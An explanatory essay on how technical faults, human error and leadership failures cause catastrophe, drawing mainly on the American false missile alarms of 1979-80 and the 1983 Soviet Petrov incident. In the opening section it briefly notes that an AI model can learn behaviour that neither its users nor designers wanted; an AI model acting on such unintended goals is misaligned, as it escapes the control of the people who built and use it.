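# Human error, irrational leadership and technical failure as causes of catastrophe in nuclear and AI systems

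## Three kinds of failure and how to tell them apart

The worst failures of nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do far more harm than an ordinary industrial accident. Such a failure may begin with a machine malfunction, an error by the people who run the machine, or a bad decision by whoever is in charge of the whole system. Safety researchers have long disagreed about which of these is the greatest concern. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason reviewed disasters including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and judged that human failures had played the dominant part in all of them. He extended this judgement to hazardous systems in general in *Understanding adverse events* (1995). Whether it holds for nuclear weapons and AI depends a good deal on how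 the three categories are defined.

A technical failure occurs when hardware, software or a trained AI model does not behave as its designers intended, as when a chip in a warning computer fails and the screens show missiles that nobody has fired. Human error is an action or omission by an operator, analyst or engineer that departs from what the person intended or the task required, such as a technician reconnecting two cables the wrong way round. Leadership failure is a harmful decision by someone with authority over the whole system, which may result from bias, impairment, misinformation or recklessness. For example, a drunk president might order a strike that he would have refused when sober.

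Some events are hard to assign to a single kind of failure. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed although every part of it worked. Its landing legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software treated those signals as proof of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut the engines down too early. This was a technical failure, because the craft as a whole did not behave as its designers intended, but it happened because the designers had overlooked an interaction between two working components. AI models raise the same difficulty. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that a model can learn behaviour that neither its users nor its designers wanted, even if no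 component breaks.

The share of causes attributed to human error depends on how the term is defined. Reason took his figures from an American nuclear industry body, which had analysed 180 reports of significant events at power plants in 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It classed 52% of them as human performance problems, 33% as design deficiencies and 7% as manufacturing deficiencies. Reason added these together and concluded that at least 92% of the root causes were man-made, but he estimated that operators had initiated only about 8%. Human error can therefore account for 8%, 52% or 92% of the same root causes, which is one reason why shares of blame cannot simply be added up. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collects estimates from several industries that attribute 50% to 90% of accidents to human failure,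 and these need the same caution.

### How people err

Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* sorts errors by what the person meant to do. In a slip, the plan is sound but the action goes wrong, as when a physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5. In a lapse, the plan is sound but memory fails, as when a nurse forgets a dose and gives it late. A mistake is a fault in the plan itself. For example, a physician may use the wrong formula to adjust a drug for a patient with kidney disease, or may not know that such patients need an adjustment.

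Violations differ from errors because the person breaks a rule on purpose. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says they are usually well-meaning. People cut corners to get the job done, often because the equipment is poor or the rule is unworkable. These distinctions affect which remedy will work. Training can prevent mistakes but does little against slips and lapses, which happen to skilled people on familiar tasks. HSE hopes to reduce those through better design.

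All of these types of error occur in everyday life as well as in disasters. Reason warns against assuming that a terrible outcome must have been caused by a monumental blunder. The same sort of slip that leads someone to turn on a kettle instead of a toaster can contribute to an explosion when a reactor operator makes it. The outcomes differ because of the surroundings, which Reason addresses in his other distinction, between active errors and latent faults.

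An active error causes harm at once, and the person who makes it is usually on the front line, such as a pilot, controller or duty officer. A latent fault is a weakness in design, procedure or staffing that does no harm until another event exposes it. The crew of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* made an active error when they left Zeebrugge with the bow doors open, but they were overworked and short-handed, and management was pressing them to keep a tight schedule. James Reason compares latent faults to pathogens that a body carries without falling ill. An accident needs several causes to combine, "each one necessary but singly insufficient", and the higher a person's position, the more latent faults they can introduce.

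The picture is persuasive, perhaps too easily, because after any accident an investigator can find some weakness that was there beforehand. Reason himself conceded that his metaphor would be worth little if latent faults showed up only in retrospect, and he asked for indicators that could identify them in advance. A latent-fault explanation of a nuclear or AI incident is therefore much stronger if someone had noticed the weakness before the event.

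### What "irrational leader" can mean

People who fear an irrational leader may have any of four things in mind. The most ordinary is biased judgement, in which a healthy, sober leader errs in the way everyone does. Reason traces tunnel vision and confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes) to the same mental shortcuts that make people competent. Leveson and colleagues give an example from the Challenger launch. The shuttle's booster joints had a second O-ring, or rubber seal, behind the first, and this backup wrongly convinced the decision-makers that the shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather.

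Illness or intoxication is a loss of capacity. A stroke, a fever, heavy medication or alcohol may leave a leader unable to weigh evidence that he or she could have weighed a week earlier, and unaware of the change. A reckless leader may have full capacity, see the danger accurately and still choose to risk other people's lives. A leader may also feign madness in the hope that an adversary will give way to someone who seems capable of anything, a strategy that writers on deterrence call the madman theory. That leader may be reasoning coldly, but the adversary may believe the act and strike first, or subordinates may be unable to tell it from real madness.

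It is hard to tell from outside why a leader has made a wild threat, but the right safeguard depends on the cause. Frank advisers may correct a bias, but they will not help if the leader already knows the risks and does not care. An incapacitated leader has to be temporarily replaced.

A leader can also reason well from false information. A president who orders retaliation because every sensor and adviser reports incoming missiles may have made no error of logic. The decision would still be a leadership failure in the sense used here, since the harm passes through it, but the fix should be aimed at the people or systems that supplied the false information. Horowitz and colleagues draw a related distinction between two kinds of unintended escalation. Escalation is accidental when a malfunction, a human error or loose control over its forces leads a state to commit an act it never intended.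 It is inadvertent when the state meant to commit the act but did not know that it crossed an adversary's red line, which can happen without anyone being irrational or careless.

### From sensor to weapon

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. In the United States, radars and satellites send data to warning centres, facilities that, in Jeffrey Larsen's description, collect and interpret early warning information. If the centres identify an attack or an anomaly, the president immediately confers over emergency communication lines with senior advisers, including the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the advisers assess the possible attack, the head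 of Strategic Command explains the options for retaliation, and the president decides. The decision then goes to the forces as an authenticated emergency action message. Harvey's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* lists sending these messages as one of the system's functions.

The president has sole authority, meaning the power to order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. Advisers may offer advice, but the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that they must then transmit and implement the order. General Mark Milley wrote in a 2021 memorandum, which the Service cites, that as chairman of the Joint Chiefs he was part of the "chain of communication", not the chain of command.

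According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2018), analysts estimate that a president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information about an attack, review the options and choose. The deadline comes from the option to launch on warning, which means firing on sensor evidence before any warhead has exploded. American planners kept that option in the Cold War so that even a massive surprise attack could not prevent retaliation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* reports that some experts consider a single decision-maker combined with launch on warning the arrangement most open to miscalculation. Defenders of the current posture reply that enough American weapons would survive an attack to retaliate, and that a president is not obliged to fire early. That is correct, but it relies on the president remembering in those few minutes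 that waiting is allowed.

Everyone in this chain has to avoid both acting on a false alarm and failing to act on a real attack. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". Political authorities demand that nuclear weapons always work at a moment's notice and never go off by accident or without authority, according to a passage from the political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

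Avoiding missed attacks and avoiding false alarms can require opposite design choices. Suppose two independent sensors each give a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 100 and miss 1 real attack in 100. If either sensor alone can raise the alarm, the pair misses only 1 attack in 10,000 but gives a false alarm on about 2 quiet days in 100. If both must agree, the pair gives a false alarm on only 1 quiet day in 10,000 but misses about 2 attacks in 100. Changing the rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better sensors reduce both, and more time to check would also help.

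False alarms are a greater problem when real cases are rare. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) gives the example of the South Wales police, whose face-recognition system found 234 wanted people at 15 public events but also produced 2,451 false alarms, 91.3% of all its alarms. Catching every real case requires a low detection threshold, which leads to false alarms. Nuclear warning is the extreme case. No state has yet fired nuclear missiles at another, so every warning of such an attack has been false. Reason observes that false alarms wear away operators' trust in their instruments. That distrust can keep operators from acting on a false alarm, but it can also lead them to dismiss a warning of a real attack. The opposite fault, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook the evidence against it.

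### Are such accidents normal?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, thought that some systems would fail however well people ran them. He developed the argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on the accident: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". His theory concerns systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot make out at the time. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly, with so little slack, that nobody can step in. In a system with both, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. Perrow called this a normal accident because it is normal for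 that kind of system, though it may be rare.

If Perrow is right, redundancy and training will both help less than expected. A backup adds another part that can interact with the others, may share a hidden weakness with the part it backs up, and encourages people to take greater risks. Training is limited because people can rehearse only the accidents that somebody has imagined.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few disasters, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They argue that redundancy works in these high-reliability organisations. At least three people control the setting of a carrier's arresting gear, for example, so one person's slip does not send an aircraft over the side. They argue that constant training works too, because it prepares people near a problem to act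 without waiting for orders. Reason retells an observation from this research that when an air traffic controller has too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gather round in silence, point at the danger spots, and leave once the load eases.

Robertson's review of *The Limits of Safety* recounts how Sagan tested the two theories against nuclear history, in particular the Cuban missile crisis, the American early warning organisation and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule. The results favoured Perrow. Sagan's abstract *Limits of safety* reports previously unknown near-accidents with American weapons and gives three reasons for pessimism: redundant devices often share hidden failures, one breakdown quickly causes others, and people with parochial interests are slow to learn from what went wrong. Sagan later applied the argument about redundancy to guards at nuclear sites. Ghaffarzadegan's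 *How a System Backfires* (2008) found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses in a simulation. Bunn objected in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring no benefit.

Leveson and colleagues criticise both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, but when Leveson and colleagues wrote, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners crash very rarely. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations because they were safe, so they could not show that the practices they saw there caused the safety. Those organisations also had stable, well-understood technology and plenty of slack. Leveson and colleagues' position on redundancy seems the most useful. They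 argue that redundancy protects against random failures of single parts but does little against a design error that all the parts share.

In one of their examples, even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing. This rule is safe because aborting is nearly always safe. An officer in a nuclear warning centre has no equivalent option, because holding back is safe if the alarm is false but may be disastrous if it is real. AI developers face a different obstacle. They work with a technology that changes quickly and that nobody fully understands, which is nearly the opposite of the conditions on those carriers. Dietterich advises deploying AI only where the surrounding organisation can achieve high reliability.

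### Four questions for every case

A catastrophe may start with a failed component, an active error or a leader's choice, and this trigger is usually the part that reaches the headlines.

Latent faults, tight coupling and lack of time can let a failure grow. An inquiry that stops at "operator error" never examines these conditions, and HSE tells investigators not to stop there.

A failure may have been stopped by a device that worked as designed, or by a person who departed from procedure and turned out to be right. HSE cautions firms against planning on operators who will "intervene heroically in emergencies". A rescue of that kind is evidence that people can catch failures, but weak evidence that the next person on shift would do the same.

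A near miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe if one or more further safeguards had failed. Leveson and colleagues remark that readers can take Sagan's collection of near misses as proof of luck or of robust defences. Choosing between those readings requires counting the safeguards that were still working when the event ended, then asking whether a single fault could have disabled several of them at once.

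## A training tape and a faulty chip: the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In October 1960 an American early warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, the radar had picked up echoes from the Moon, and officers quickly realised that the report was false. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* dates the alarm to 5 October and describes dozens of supposed missiles. No part of the radar had broken. Its designers had made it powerful enough to get an echo from the Moon but had given it no way to recognise one. Like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, this technical failure began with an oversight.

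The best-known false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in the computers that carried warnings from the sensors to the people who had to assess them.

### Sensors, screens and conferences

By 1979 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars then tracked the missile. A false detection by one was unlikely to be repeated by the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), which reports the two senators' investigation for the Armed Services Committee, calls this double detection a fundamental feature of the system's design.

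NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. All three also received data directly from the satellites and from the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with data from some of the sensors.

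Doubtful data led to a conference, at one of three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference to compare what they could see. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater gave these counts:

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
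|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences followed harmless heat sources or sensor changes that might produce odd readings. Possible threats came up about twice a week, so the officers had plenty of practice dismissing them. That practice probably helped in the serious cases, but it also worried Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, who wrote of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

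Of the four threat assessment conferences, one followed a real launch. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine area near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading towards the United States. Another conference followed an alarm on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the west coast mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. The other two followed the alarms of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. The General Accounting Office's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth conference, on 6 June. This is probably wrong, since *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that same day, records that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference.

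### November 1979: test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles already on their way. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. Computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown later described the sequence in a report to President Jimmy Carter. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded the report through the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

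NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for responding to a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the display did not match the data they received directly from satellites and radars. Both systems were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found none of the submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, it took eight minutes for NORAD to declare that it was confident no attack was under way.

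Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defense secretary was on board. Accounts differ on whether the alert went further. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, while Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown's account deserves more weight because he wrote it within two weeks and had the military's reports, although he also had reason to reassure the president.

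Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, and Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, still blamed a technician and a tape. The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and part of the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. Investigators worked for four months but could not reproduce the fault. In a letter to the Air Force chief of staff, NORAD's commander left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both (Hartinger, 1980).

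Even so, the alarm depended on NORAD's procedure of running tests on a shared computer. Whatever moved the data across, the data could not have reached the live screens from a separate machine. NORAD officers had recognised this danger beforehand and asked for an isolated test computer, but the request was refused for "lack of funds". The shared computer was therefore a well-documented latent fault.

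Brown assured Carter that the error could not recur because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March a computer at a radar site still under test took a simulated target for a real one. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position or, according to the Pentagon's research chief, obeyed a mistaken order from an American station to do so. Staff recognised both errors immediately, helped on the second day by two new precautions, an open telephone line and 72 hours' notice of the test.

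### June 1980: random twos

The next alarms started with a broken part. On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to react. The fault returned at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, when SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more. Brown put the larger number at 200 in another memorandum to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

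SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers within two minutes and had them start their engines, because his instructions required this on any indication of attack. Brown (1980) reminded Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air in earlier decades. By 1980 the bombers waited on the ground, where an attack could destroy them, so the crews had to respond even to a warning that later proved absurd.

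The display cleared and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. Six minutes after the first warning, SAC's screens showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. The emergency command aircraft near Washington taxied out for take-off, and the senior watch officer at the Pentagon held it there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Defense Department. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat. The Pentagon closed its threat assessment conference 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

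Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack could produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD's own screens had stayed clear throughout because their data came by another route. This helped NORAD dismiss the alarm, but it also kept NORAD from seeing what it was sending to everyone else.

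To find the failed part that had caused the first June alarm, NORAD returned the computers to their 3 June configuration and installed a software trap to catch any repetition of the error. It did this on equipment still connected to the nuclear forces, which led to a second false alarm on the afternoon of 6 June, when the error recurred and the trap missed it. SAC's screens showed 2,000 missiles, and its crews again ran to their aircraft and started engines. The Pentagon convened a missile display conference after two minutes, NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC stood its crews down 17 minutes after the alarm began.

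Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the device that put NORAD's warnings into message form. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check that its lines to the other posts were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so 000 might arrive as 002 or 200, and the receiving computer displayed it as a count of missiles.

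No designer can prevent every chip failure, but people chose to use an attack message as a line test and to send it without adequate checks for corruption. With a different format, the same broken chip might have produced only an unreadable status report. The Pentagon listed "faulty message design" as a cause alongside the chip, and GAO attributed the then-recent failures to procedural errors and software design. The technical diagnosis was also less certain than accounts of the 46-cent chip suggest. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

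### The call to Brzezinski

One of these alarms apparently came within a minute of reaching the president. Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff, described it in a 1996 memoir. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski wanted confirmation before he called Carter, and a second call raised the figure to 2,200. He was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and he let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

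Gates blamed the false alarm on exercise tapes, which suggests the call came in November 1979. The National Security Archive used that date in 2012, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980.

The June date fits better. According to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), officials told the press that the November alarm had come in the morning and had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials. It also lasted only six to eight minutes, which leaves little time for three calls with pauses between them. The 3 June alarm began before 2:30 a.m. and lasted half an hour. Odom followed it and wrote afterwards, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". The figure of 2,200 contains only digits that the faulty chip could produce, although 250 does not.

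The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a third night alarm, on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon woke Odom over the falling rocket body. This cannot be Gates's story, because it involved a single missile and Odom told Brzezinski about it afterwards in a memorandum, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). Gates was retelling someone else's experience some sixteen years later, and he may well have combined the June call with the cause of the November alarm.

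Whatever its date, the call weakens the claim that everyone immediately recognized the alarms as false. Brzezinski had only a telephone, not the sensor displays the duty officers could see, and according to Gates he believed what he heard.

### Did the safeguards cause the danger or contain it?

Scott Sagan distrusted added safeguards because each is another part that can fail and give the rest of the system false information. People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking.

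In June 1980, the test messages sent constantly to guard against a dead line misled the other safeguards by carrying a false warning of attack. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because the conference had met, even though NORAD's commander had already dismissed the warning. It stayed in the air for several hours.

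According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, Sagan also thought that the alarms might have gone worse in other circumstances. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false data, the sensors would have detected real launches. In a political crisis, nervous officers might have sent the bombers into the air. He accused defence officials of blaming cheap chips and individual blunders to avoid examining the design of the command system. Brown's advice to Carter on handling the press gives this accusation some support. Brown recommended saying that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action, which is more confidence than a few good outcomes can justify.

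The counterargument is that the cross-checks worked every time. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. They argued that people had evaluated the bad data correctly, that starting the bombers' engines was a prudent way to protect them, and that any attack would have required many further decisions. GAO, however, reported in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and its officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

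These judgements are compatible if they concern different dangers. On 3 June the false data never reached the sensors, the direct lines from them or NORAD's own screens, and a launch would still have needed an order from the president. Several safeguards therefore survived the fault. There was less protection in November because the false attack was coherent and appeared on NORAD's own screens as well as everyone else's, so the sensors were the main evidence against it. Probably neither alarm came close to causing an American launch, but both could have alarmed Moscow, which might have detected the American alert without knowing its cause. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter after the November alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked a Pentagon official whether Soviet duty officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction.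 He could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

The cross-checks also worked partly because the faults in November and June were in the computers, while the sensors were reporting correctly. When a sensor is wrong, as on 3 October 1979, officers have less to check a warning against. Odom wrote that the experience made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that he argued that autumn against a plan to launch missiles on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough".

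Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts after officers had recognised the data as false, and asked whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of nonsensical data. Brown feared that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

### Repairs

NORAD replaced the zero-filled test message with one that reported only the state of the line. It added software to check that outgoing messages matched incoming ones, an alarm that sounded when a message reported attacking missiles, and a screen that finally let its officers see what they were sending. The command posts kept a voice line open so that their staff could immediately compare what they were seeing. NORAD also got its separate test centre, in Colorado Springs. Officials completed the approvals in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and the centre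 began work in September 1980. The test centre and the other fixes cost over $16 million, according to GAO.

SAC changed its rule for readying the bombers. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), SAC would now wait until NORAD was confident in its system or until data came directly from the sensors. This reduces false alerts but adds some delay in a real attack, when the bombers would have only minutes to escape.

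In June 1980, Odom advised Brzezinski that the military "cannot be left to review the problems alone" and called for an outside commission (Odom, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*). He also wanted forces and leaders able to survive an attack, so that a president could choose when to respond instead of having to act within the few minutes that NORAD's warning allowed. Carter signed directives on the continuity of government and on nuclear targeting that summer. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the relevant State Department records, the false alarms had increased his administration's concern about command and control.

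The computers took longer to improve. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), GAO found that NORAD had addressed the known faults but that false events had not stopped. A year later, the four main command posts still did not process and display warning data identically, according to The IT Law Wiki's summary of another GAO report.

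## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the officer who disbelieved it

American officers had exposed the computer errors of 1979 and 1980 by checking the sensors. That check was much weaker in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, because the false signal came from a sensor, a satellite whose data led a computer to report five missiles launched from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, and admirers later called him the man who saved the world. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, thinks that Petrov did the right thing but that nobody would have fired in any case.

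### Sunlight over Montana

The radars that ringed the Soviet Union could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, which left leaders at most 15 minutes to decide what to do. As Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), the Soviet Union built satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and extend that time to perhaps 30 minutes. The satellite system, Oko, went into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

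Oko satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, through a thick layer of atmosphere. The designers expected the air to absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below, so that it would not hide a missile's exhaust or be mistaken for it. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was about 32,000 kilometres up, and Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana, lay directly between it and the Sun. Forden and colleagues suspect that high clouds over the base reflected concentrated sunlight at the sensor. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but this alignment, which could occur near the autumn equinox, could make them act like mirrors. Because the clouds were high, there was also much less air between them and the satellite to absorb the reflection.

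Forden and colleagues call this a guess. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), a Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. The two explanations are compatible, since the software should have rejected the reflection. This was the same kind of technical failure as the 1960 false alarm caused by echoes from the Moon.

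At Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south of Moscow, a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". Petrov told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Within minutes it had reported four more launches, and the message changed to one of missile attack. The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction, but they saw no missiles in the images from the satellite's sensors. Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm. According to a note added to a reprint of *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), he made up his mind in less than five minutes. He told the BBC that he was sure only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

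The BBC's article says that Petrov decided not to report the launches, but it also describhis telephone call. In that call he disclosed the alarm and gave his own judgement of it, although the protocol, by his account, required him to rely on the computer.

### Petrov's reasons

Petrov's best-known reason for disbelieving the alarm was the small number of missiles. He had been trained to expect hundreds in an American attack, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five. This was sensible but not conclusive, because the count had risen from one to five in a few minutes and might have kept rising.

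He also knew the system well. According to Russia Matters, he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, spent most of his time refining Oko's software, and worked regular shifts at the centre to keep in practice. He knew that Oko was new and had given false alarms before. Even the strength of the alert made him suspicious, because a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that a real launch could have passed them all under the conditions that night.

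The blank satellite picture was better evidence of a false alarm than the lack of radar confirmation. In an interview published in the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov said he had been influenced by the lack of confirmation from ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites. But a missile from Montana would have taken around half an hour to arrive, and the radars could have detected it only in the second half of its flight, so they would have shown nothing five minutes into a real attack. The picture was useful immediately because it could show that the computer had misread the data. But it came from the same satellites as the alarm, so a different kind of sensor would have been a better check.

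Finally, Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely, even amid the tensions of 1983. Many Soviet leaders were less confident. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. In November NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Just afterwards, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned that such exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment of armed forces" (National Security Archive, 2018).

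Petrov never claimed to have been certain that the alarm was false, and he put the odds at 50-50 in both interviews. He thought it was lucky that he was on duty. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others were professional soldiers who would have raised the alarm. Nobody can test this claim, and he is not a neutral witness, but he had seen his colleagues close to panic.

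Petrov's superiors gave him no reward. Investigators reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook, and he believed they wanted to blame human error so that nobody would have to admit the satellites had gone into service too early. Sagan accused American officials of something similar after the alarms of 1980. The incident stayed secret until the Soviet Union collapsed and Colonel General Yury Votintsev, Petrov's former commander, spoke about it publicly.

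### What would have happened without him

In the standard account, Petrov kept a faulty computer from starting a nuclear war. The BBC's article says that Soviet protocol called for retaliation, and that in the climate of 1983 retaliation would have been "almost certain". Podvig co-wrote the 2000 article that called the incident "all but disastrous" but also said that the arrangements for authorising a launch were unclear. By 2025 he had concluded that the danger was "somewhat exaggerated".

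Above Petrov's centre were the command posts of the early warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and only the General Staff could begin the procedure for retaliation. Podvig thinks the computer's alarm had already reached all of them automatically, ahead of Petrov's assessment. He finds no evidence that anyone higher up was preparing to treat the attack as real. Officers there had seen false alarms before, and he thinks they would probably have recognised this one without Petrov's help.

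If they had believed it, the political and military leaders would next have held a conference call. Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet General Secretary, unlike an American president, did not have sole authority. He argues that the leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command in response to a warning.

In peacetime the Soviet system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connected the channels through which such an order could travel, but did not itself launch any missiles. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only then would the leaders decide whether to fire, and they could still decline, for instance if they took a single explosion to be an accident.

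The Soviet Union deliberately planned to retaliate only after being hit. In the late 1960s rival missile designers argued so fiercely about strategy that people called the dispute the "small civil war". The government commission that settled it considered launch on warning and rejected it. American missiles were not then accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, and Soviet radars could not give enough notice to launch before American missiles landed. The military also needed only a fraction of its weapons to survive an attack. One Soviet document estimated that about 15% of mobile launchers would survive and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. By 1983 the armed forces were preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way, but even this plan depended on detecting the first explosions.

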